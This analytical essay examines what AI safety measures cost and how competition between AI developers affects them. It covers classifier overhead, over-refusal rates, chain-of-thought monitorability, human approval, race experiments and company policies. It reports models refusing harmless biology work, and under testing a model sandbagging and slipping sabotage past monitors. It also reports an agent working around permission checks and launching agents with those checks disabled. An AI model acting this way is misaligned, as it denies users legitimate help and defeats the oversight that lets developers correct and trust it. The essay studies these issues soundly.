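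The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces internally while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, or 21,000 times as many.

| Filter | Computation (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
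|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation required. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. If efficiency improves threefold a year, those gains would offset the overhead in about three days, down from about ten weeks for the original version.

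Refusals fell by less than a comparison of the two papers suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the old design refused only 0.073% of requests in their own study. The final version also refuses slightly more requests than the two versions before it. Anthropic made all of these measurements on its own product.

### Whose requests get refused?

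A refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests is low, but refusals are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist may run into them regularly, while someone who asks for recipes may never see one.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, gave Claude models biological sequences to assess, some harmless and some for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Sonnet refused only slightly more of the toxins, 83% compared with 76%, so most of its mistaken refusals added little caution. The figures don't show whether training or a filter caused each refusal, but a biologist loses the same help either way.

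Some safeguards make a system very little less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, with no added instructions from Anthropic, gave harmless answers to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website, the model gave harmless answers to 99.5% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

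A developer may also make its safeguards too strict on purpose. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber filters a wide safety margin and expects them to block some harmless work. They block fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's filters do. Opus 5 is less capable at cyberattacks.

Even rare interventions can affect most long jobs. When Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, the filters switched fewer than 1% of turns to another model, but 72% of attempts had at least one switch. If a filter wrongly stops one step in 2,000 at random, a 1,000-step job has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

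### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only organizations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. When Fable's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Safety training can't explain a difference between Fable's and Mythos's scores because both had the same training.

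On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable's safeguards seem to lower its score by about five points, or 8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so chance could explain part of the gap. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were only three points apart.

Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5 (52.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3% on the public leaderboard). On this test, Anthropic could withhold some of Fable 5.1's ability from the public without losing first place among those models.

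The comparison doesn't separate mistaken blocks from those Anthropic wanted. It also leaves out the cost of running the filters and any ability that safety training removed from both models. The loss depends on the substitute model, since a developer without a good older one would lose more each time its filters blocked a request.

On another test, Toolathlon, safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by at most 4.6 points. Fable scored 77.8% over 324 attempts at office, web and data tasks. Another model took over in 11 attempts, and the filters ended four more, which counted as failures. The 4.6-point limit assumes that all 15 attempts failed because of the safeguards.

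Safeguards reduce Fable's performance far more in cybersecurity. Its filters were triggered so consistently during Anthropic's cyber tests that the company considers Fable's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 98% of trials, while Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 52%.

The filters also keep legitimate security teams from using that ability, so Anthropic plans to give vetted teams access to Mythos. The company sells business customers a product that uses Mythos to scan their code for flaws, so it can earn money from some of the ability it withholds.

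In Anthropic's audits, Fable behaved slightly worse when the filters could switch a conversation to another model, because that model was less well aligned.

OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra also refuses advanced cyber requests. For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Switching off a filter wouldn't undo refusals that come from training, so it's harder to measure how much of the model's ability they withhold.

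A restriction can also hinder the developer's rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic's competitors are among the customers most likely to want that help. After protests, the company changed the plan within 48 hours, and users now see when the filters switch them to Opus 4.8.

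### The monitorability tax

One model can read another's chain of thought and raise an alarm if, for example, the other model writes that it plans to cheat on a test. This works only while the written reasoning is understandable and reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI calls what developers give up to keep the reasoning that way the "monitorability tax".

Making a model easier to monitor can take more computation. A small model that reasons at length may do a task as well as a large one that reasons briefly, and it gives the monitor more to read. If the small model costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens, the developer pays 50% more.

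The developer may also have to give up useful training methods. If it penalises a model for writing out suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and misbehave anyway. The developer may also have to avoid efficient designs in which more of the reasoning happens inside the network, where people can't read it.

OpenAI used such a design in Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

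On September 3, 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which called the fall in monitorability "substantial". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* explains that OpenAI tested monitorability both under ordinary conditions and while pushing the model to evade its monitors.

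Astra's reasoning contained incriminating information less often than its predecessor's. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. These results don't show how much of the change came from the looped design.

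OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop could be due to that reasoning being less revealing.

OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. It is therefore using more compute to monitor reasoning that reveals less. A 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

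Safeguards on a developer's own work matter more in a race than safeguards on its customers' use. OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal use, isolates it more strictly, and requires an alignment evaluation before employees can use a model like it. In August, when staff moved paused Astra work to more secure systems, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment jobs.

### Guarding against the AI itself

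The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guard against people who misuse Claude. They add only about 1% to computation because a probe clears about 94.5% of exchanges and only the other 5.5% go to a larger classifier. That classifier accounts for nearly all of the added computation, so using it to check every exchange would raise the increase to about 18%.

A quick first check works well for weapons because the subject is narrow. But an AI working against its developer wouldn't need to mention any forbidden subject. It could leave a security flaw in routine code, and a monitor would have to understand the code well enough to detect it. Monitoring everything with a second model that costs as much to run as the first would double the running cost, which is equivalent to a delay of more than seven months if efficiency improves threefold a year.

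Anthropic has already had to strengthen its monitoring. In tests called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Against a monitor based on Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned first and 22% when it didn't. Against a weaker monitor based on Opus 4.6, the earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 15% either way. The upgraded monitor roughly offset the newer model's greater skill when that model reasoned first, but not when it didn't.

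Researchers might cut these costs as quickly as they cut the cost of filters. Probes add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, and they examine its internal activity, so they could still work if its written reasoning became unreadable. But probes have to be trained on examples, and realistic examples of a capable AI hiding its aims are much harder to produce than conversations about weapons, which researchers can generate in any number.

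*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring written reasoning will very probably be inadequate for the ways developers now use it. More computing power wouldn't help if the reasoning no longer contained the evidence monitors look for.

### Waiting for a person

Human approval gets relatively more expensive as AI improves, because people don't speed up with it. The strongest models already work for close to 20 hours on some tasks in FrontierSWE v2, an engineering benchmark. Suppose an AI has to ask for approval 20 times during a 20-hour job and waits ten minutes each time. The job then takes 17% longer than it would without approval. If the AI becomes faster but still has to ask 20 times, the slowdown grows:

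| AI's speed | Time spent working | Time spent waiting | Time taken, compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.17 times as long |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 100 times faster | 12 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 72 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 168 times |

In this example, approval causes Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown once the AI is about 600 times faster than today's. A filter's 1% of added computation and Fable's 8% loss on Terminal-Bench are both far smaller penalties.

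The AI could work on something else while it waits, so the developer would lose less output overall. But each job would still take just as long, which matters if the developer's next research step depends on the result.

Someone also has to approve the AIs' requests. If 1,000 AIs each ask for approval six times an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each request, the developer needs 200 people working without a break. It could ask them to review only important actions, but then something else has to decide which actions are important. It could also let them approve requests without reading them properly, which would save time but provide little protection.

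Requiring approval works only if the AI can't get around it. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to act without required approval. In internal use, it sometimes worked around broken permission checks, and very rarely it started other agents with those checks switched off. The company said the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, though a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 cases per million outputs.

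The faster AI becomes, the more a developer could gain by dropping approval itself. At 100 times today's speed, an AI could finish the job in the example in 12 minutes without approval, instead of about three and a half hours with it.

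## Do developers skip safety when it costs them ground?

People's choices between speed and safety are much easier to observe in a game than inside a company. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play rival companies in a technology race. Han had also worked on the model with the dilemma zone. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them South African, with an average age in the late twenties.

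### The game

The players raced in pairs. In each round, both chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing what the other had picked. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points straight away:

| Player's move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers couldn't have a setback, but they didn't get the prize if the winner had one.

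In a nine-round race, two players who always chose the safe move would finish with 59 points each. Two who never chose it would average 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. So players had a lot to gain from both playing safe in the 60% and 90% groups, but nothing in the 10% group. Even where they had a lot to gain, the temptation to make an unsafe move was strong, because one was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. The player who made it could expect about 99 points, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% risk of a setback.

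### What predicted unsafe moves?

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the latter two, although they had predicted before collecting any data that people would be more careful at 90%. Players' attitude to risk didn't predict how they played the race either, though the researchers had expected it to matter. They measured it by having each player first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

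The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. This table converts the results of their fullest statistical model into changes in the odds of an unsafe move:

| Factor | Change in odds | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | +83% | Strong |
| Player is one step behind, after two safe moves | +34% | Borderline |
| Player's first move was unsafe | +24% | Weak |
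| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | −12% | Not significant |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | −17% | Not significant |
| One step up the scale of gambles | −2% | Not significant |

For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe move, a rival's unsafe move raised that chance to about 65%, and being a step behind raised it to about 57%.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose unsafe moves is fragile, despite the paper's title. The effect just reaches statistical significance in one version of the model (p = 0.048) but not when the researchers leave out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also applies only after both players have just played safe. In a simpler model that combines all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe move. The effect is hard to isolate partly because unsafe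 moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were reckless from the start.

The finding about rivals is much firmer but still a correlation. Each player's choices depended on everything that had already happened in the race, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as the effect of a single move.

### Language models play the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han then worked with a larger team to have language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

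Players with similar averages could behave very differently. Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to risk far more than people did. Sonnet 5 was most like people in that its rival's last move was the best predictor of its own next move.

GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so adding rivals didn't steadily raise its rate. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%.

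A sentence in the prompt could affect a model's behavior more than anything in the game. A model's rate of unsafe moves differed by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on whether the researchers told it that it was running a company with a very cautious executive or a very risk-loving one. When they tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

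### Why the games say little about companies

The human players competed for £2 against a stranger they couldn't talk to. They had no customers, regulators or reputation to worry about, and their accidents hurt nobody else. Companies negotiate with each other, hear from their own staff and can choose among many degrees of caution.

No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. Unsafe moves earned more points in every round, and some people may have chosen them for that reason alone. Like Han's earlier model, the game represents only a performance penalty, not late safety work.

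The language models' choices are even weaker evidence about companies, because they changed so much with the wording of the prompt. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely show that competition caused a real company to skip safety work. They would need to show that the work was necessary, that the company skipped it, and that the company would have done it if no rival had been close.

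By April 2025, OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since releasing GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Longer reviews would delay releases. But the length of a review is a poor measure of how much safety work a company did, and GPT-4's seven-month wait is an unusual baseline.

OpenAI gave its reasons for faster testing in the version of its Preparedness Framework published that month. It said new reasoning methods let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed faster tests. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to misuse the model, follows if an internal safety group asks for it. OpenAI also expected to reuse many safeguards, so most releases would need few new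 ones.

Those reasons don't depend on having rivals. Even a company with no competitors could want to release each improvement quickly, because customers will pay for it. OpenAI also had some reason to think long reviews were unnecessary, as its tests had so far shown that even its best models couldn't cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But rivals may still have influenced how often it released models, and the company chose how much testing to fit between releases.

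Under this system, if a model stays below the warning level on a weak automated test, the safety group may decide that no further work is needed, and then nobody runs the slower tests that might have found the problem. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers covered by the framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said persuasion didn't fit that definition and would be handled through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The removal looks more like a judgement about which risks belong in the framework than a response to a rival, although it also left OpenAI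 with less to test.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Fortune reported that another passage in the framework, which refers directly to competition, had also drawn criticism. It says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so. The company would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

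Losing the lead would not be enough to trigger this clause. OpenAI included it because a rival's release could limit how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards prevent, which would be true even if OpenAI had no interest in winning the race. For example, if another company's model lets anyone plan a serious cyberattack, a criminal whose request OpenAI blocks can use that model instead.

The reasoning is much weaker for an AI that might act against its own developer. If another company loses control of its AI, that doesn't make OpenAI's any safer, and the world may be less able to handle a second failure. Yet the clause covers every category in the framework, including AI that improves itself.

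The promise to stay safer than the other developer also guarantees little if that developer has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is a stronger limit, but several companies could each relax their rules by an amount that seems harmless on its own.

Weaker safeguards under the clause could block fewer useful requests and take OpenAI less time to build. But the clause only permits OpenAI to relax its requirements and doesn't show that the company has done so. OpenAI has since published a document on its legal duties in California and the European Union that describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

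### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024, the company restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*.

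What Anthropic now promises depends on its rivals. The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
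| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race with at least one careless rival | No firm promise, but it would "strongly consider" pausing |

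The last row describes the race Bostrom worried about. The second promise has a similar gap, since it lapses if even one of those rivals can't show its model is safe.

The first promise may also apply only rarely. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model roughly as one that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no rival was close behind, which is hard to get while rivals keep unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

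Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason for the change. If it stopped to work on safety while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. This is Bostrom's argument about delay, made by a company that might have to make the choice. But any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going.

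Anthropic had another reason besides competition, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The company thought its old rules discouraged it from reporting that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, it can describe a danger more openly because doing so no longer commits it to stop. That is a real advantage, but Anthropic gained it by weakening its promise to act on such a report.

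The old promise was also less binding than many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

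Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, including its classifiers, which have become cheap to run. For more dangerous models, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers, but it won't commit to meeting that standard alone. So at least one of its unconditional safeguards is cheap, while its most expensive commitments depend on what others do. A company that took both safety and competition seriously might well divide its commitments this way.

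Later revisions kept this structure. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it might pause even when none of its promises required it to. In July, it clarified that AI research tools alone wouldn't put a model over the "highly capable" threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if it would have been much slower without them. It reasoned that steady progress could be expected to continue at the same rate. The change may also mean that the promise to delay takes effect later.

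So far, the new policy is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise than of what it would do. The company was already holding back a Mythos-class model for safety reasons in the month it dropped the old commitment.

### Would they slow down if others did?

A month before Anthropic changed its policy, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down together was very hard to reach.

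If both men meant it, their companies are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. But the promise requires nothing of them while rivals keep going, so an executive who wanted to race could give the same answer, confident that nobody would test it.

Better evidence would be an offer that a rival could accept, stating a date, what would stop and how outsiders could check. Refusing such an offer would cast doubt on an executive's earlier statement, and accepting it would require the executive to give something up. The enforcement problem Amodei raised is also an obstacle, and it is unrelated to how much the companies want to win.

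### Do the pauses of 2026 count against the theory?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for safety in the summer of 2026, so competition doesn't always make developers carry on. Models from both companies had broken into other computer systems, so both had a similar problem to fix. That is a simpler explanation for the two pauses than one company copying the other, although people in the experiment did tend to match their rival's last move.

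OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well with the idea that developers become reckless when they fall behind. The company halted the rollout six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched OpenAI's best public model on Epoch AI's index.

Even so, this doesn't show that OpenAI put safety ahead of its own interests, since another public incident so soon after the summer's break-ins could have been very expensive. Safety and commercial interest are most likely to conflict over dangers that customers can't see, and outsiders know least about how developers handle them.

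Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay to pretraining. But the company took first place on Epoch's index the same month, so it was pausing while in the lead, when even a company that worries about losing its lead has some time to spare.

The public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because a company can gain credit by announcing a pause, while a skipped test usually stays secret unless an employee talks about it.

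## What makes the two costs easier to bear?

Late safety work delays a developer for a limited time. A long enough lead can cover the delay, work done in advance can shorten it, and rivals can offset it by pausing for just as long. None of this removes a performance penalty. If a safe system costs 25% more to run and both leading developers pause for six months, the one with the safe system still has the more expensive product when they resume. It needs a safety method that adds less to the running cost, or a rule that makes its rivals bear the same 25%. The rule has to last as long as the unsafe version is cheaper, because rivals could switch to that version once the rule ended.

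### How long a pause can a lead cover?

A front-runner with a four-month lead may still be ahead after stopping for six months, because followers make some of their progress by copying it. Once it stops, they have less left to copy as they get closer, so they slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two rival countries, but the same arithmetic applies to companies.

Suppose copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds a fixed amount. Let *u* be the progress from copying divided by the progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. The follower draws level after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months. If it had been keeping pace until then, the lead covers a pause

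(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

times as long as the lead itself.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Pause covered by a 4-month lead | Pause covered by a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 12 months |

If 58% of the follower's progress initially came from copying the leader, a four-month lead would be just long enough for the six months of control work that Bostrom imagined, though the front-runner would restart level with its follower. Nobody has measured the real share. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which implies that about 81% of its progress initially comes from copying. Both of Gan's time figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

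A leader can also increase how long it can pause. In the example, security good enough to halve the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as limits on chip sales might, adds 1.5 months.

### Why a safety breakthrough may not reduce risk

Safety methods that reduce the performance penalty should make AI safer if developers use the improvement for safety. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which developers can use it to increase performance instead.

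A simple example shows how. Two equal firms each choose how well their AI will perform. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, and each unit of performance adds one percentage point to the risk that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. Each firm cares only about winning safely. If it chooses performance *p* and its rival chooses *q*, its chance of doing so is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *kp*),

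where *k* is the risk added by each unit, here 0.01. Neither firm can gain by changing its choice when *kp* = 1/3 for both, so they settle at 33 units and a 33% risk.

If researchers halve *k* and both firms stay at 33 units, the risk falls to 17%. But a firm that moved up to 55 units would win 62% of the time with a 27% risk, which raises its chance of winning safely from 42% to 45%. Its rival has the same incentive, so both settle at 67 units, where their AI performs twice as well but the risk is back to 33%.

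Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, calls this risk compensation. People also take more risks when they wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets, but they usually keep some of the added safety, whereas competition can eliminate all of it.

The result changes if firms are already at the limit of what they can build. If that limit is 30 units, both firms start there, with a 30% risk, and halving *k* cuts the risk to 15%. If the limit is 50 units, the first halving only cuts the risk from 33% to 25%, because the firms speed up until they reach the limit. A second halving then cuts it to 12.5%. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are so careless that they are already going as fast as they can.

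A safety breakthrough could raise the risk. If risk grows with the square of performance, the two firms settle at a performance level where the risk is 20%. Suppose a new method cuts the risk at that level to 15% and makes risk proportional to performance. The firms then more than double their performance, and the risk rises to 33%. Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions in Trager's model.

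This is a reason to combine safety research with rules. If a regulator capped each firm's risk at 15% in the first example, the firms could build only 15 units before the breakthrough but 30 after it, nearly as much as they built without any rule. The regulator would still have to enforce the cap, since the firms would be just as tempted to break it as before.

### Would cheaper computing power help?

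Governments and chip suppliers can affect how much safety developers can afford. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with the model mentioned earlier, in which firms split their compute between safety and performance. The odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ,

and performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β. The exponents α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with the compute spent on them. The third, θ, describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

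Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a firm's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Among identical firms, cheaper compute therefore increases safety when θ is below α/β and reduces it when θ is above α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. For a firm with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, doubling both kinds of spending cuts that chance to about 17% if θ is 0.5, but raises it to about 26% if θ is 2.

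Nobody knows θ for very capable AI. Jensen and colleagues mention Bai and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size, but that finding covers only refusing harmful requests.

Cloud companies sometimes give one developer a discount on compute. In the model, a small discount can make everyone less safe, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend its cheap compute on safety. Bostrom expected a large lead to provide this kind of slack. The result assumes that the firm wants performance only to win. A firm that also profits from every improvement would have less reason to spend the compute on safety.

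If only a moderate discount is possible, which firm should get it depends on how strongly performance and safety conflict. When the conflict is strong, helping the weaker firm narrows the gap between the two, and both cut corners on safety. It is then better to help the more productive firm, or neither if the conflict is very strong. When the conflict is weak and either firm's AI could cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm can be better, because a firm that falls far behind neglects safety.

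Giving the discount to the more careful firm can backfire if that firm is only somewhat more careful, because its rival may cut safety to keep up by more than the careful firm can offset. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

### What should developers share?

Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much other information. He thought outsiders might help safety research more than capability research, because developers get less feedback about safety and can more easily fool themselves about it.

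Sharing safety methods helps with late safety work because a published method that shortens the work lets more developers finish it without losing their lead.

The benefit of sharing is less certain for a performance penalty. Suppose only one of the two firms in the earlier example has the method that halves *k*. It wins 60% of the time, and the overall risk is 32%, compared with 33% if both have the method. Sharing would therefore not improve safety, and it would cut the firm's own chance of winning safely from 43% to 33%. But if neither firm can build more than 30 units, sharing lowers the risk from 22.5% to 15% without reducing the firm's chance of winning safely. Bostrom's advice is soundest when developers can't turn extra safety into extra speed.

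He was more cautious about other kinds of openness. Telling the public what AI can do helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Publishing algorithms and source code narrows the gap between rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. In the scenario with three labs, they would slow to the pace that suits them jointly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

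The two views are compatible. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, which can shrink leads while still rewarding whoever makes the next discovery first. This can create the close race Bostrom feared. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

### Making it less costly to lose

Developers also have less reason to skip safety if they would benefit from a rival's success. Bostrom suggested they could own shares in each other or set up joint research ventures. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits they make from AI.

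*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race. Let τ be the share that the winner donates, and let *d* measure how little companies value the donations, from 0 (as much as their own profits) to 1 (no better than a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Take a leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1. If companies value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, the clause has these effects:

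| Share donated | Leader's safety | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 82% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Even the leader does better by giving most of its profits away, because it is much more likely to survive to earn them. But the clause has no effect if the companies think the donations are worthless (*d* = 1), so they would have to choose causes they all value.

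The clause takes effect only if every rival signs, so no company has to make the promise alone. Enforcement is harder, because a company that wins a race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any attempt to make it pay. The paper argues that companies have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit themselves, but they would still need a court that could enforce the promise. The clause would also do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's military power more than its profits.

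Sharing the gains helps with both of Bostrom's conditions, while a lead or a safety method with a smaller performance penalty helps with only one. A developer that shares in the gains has less to lose by accepting the delay or the penalty, though sharing reduces neither.

### Promises, audits and limits on speed

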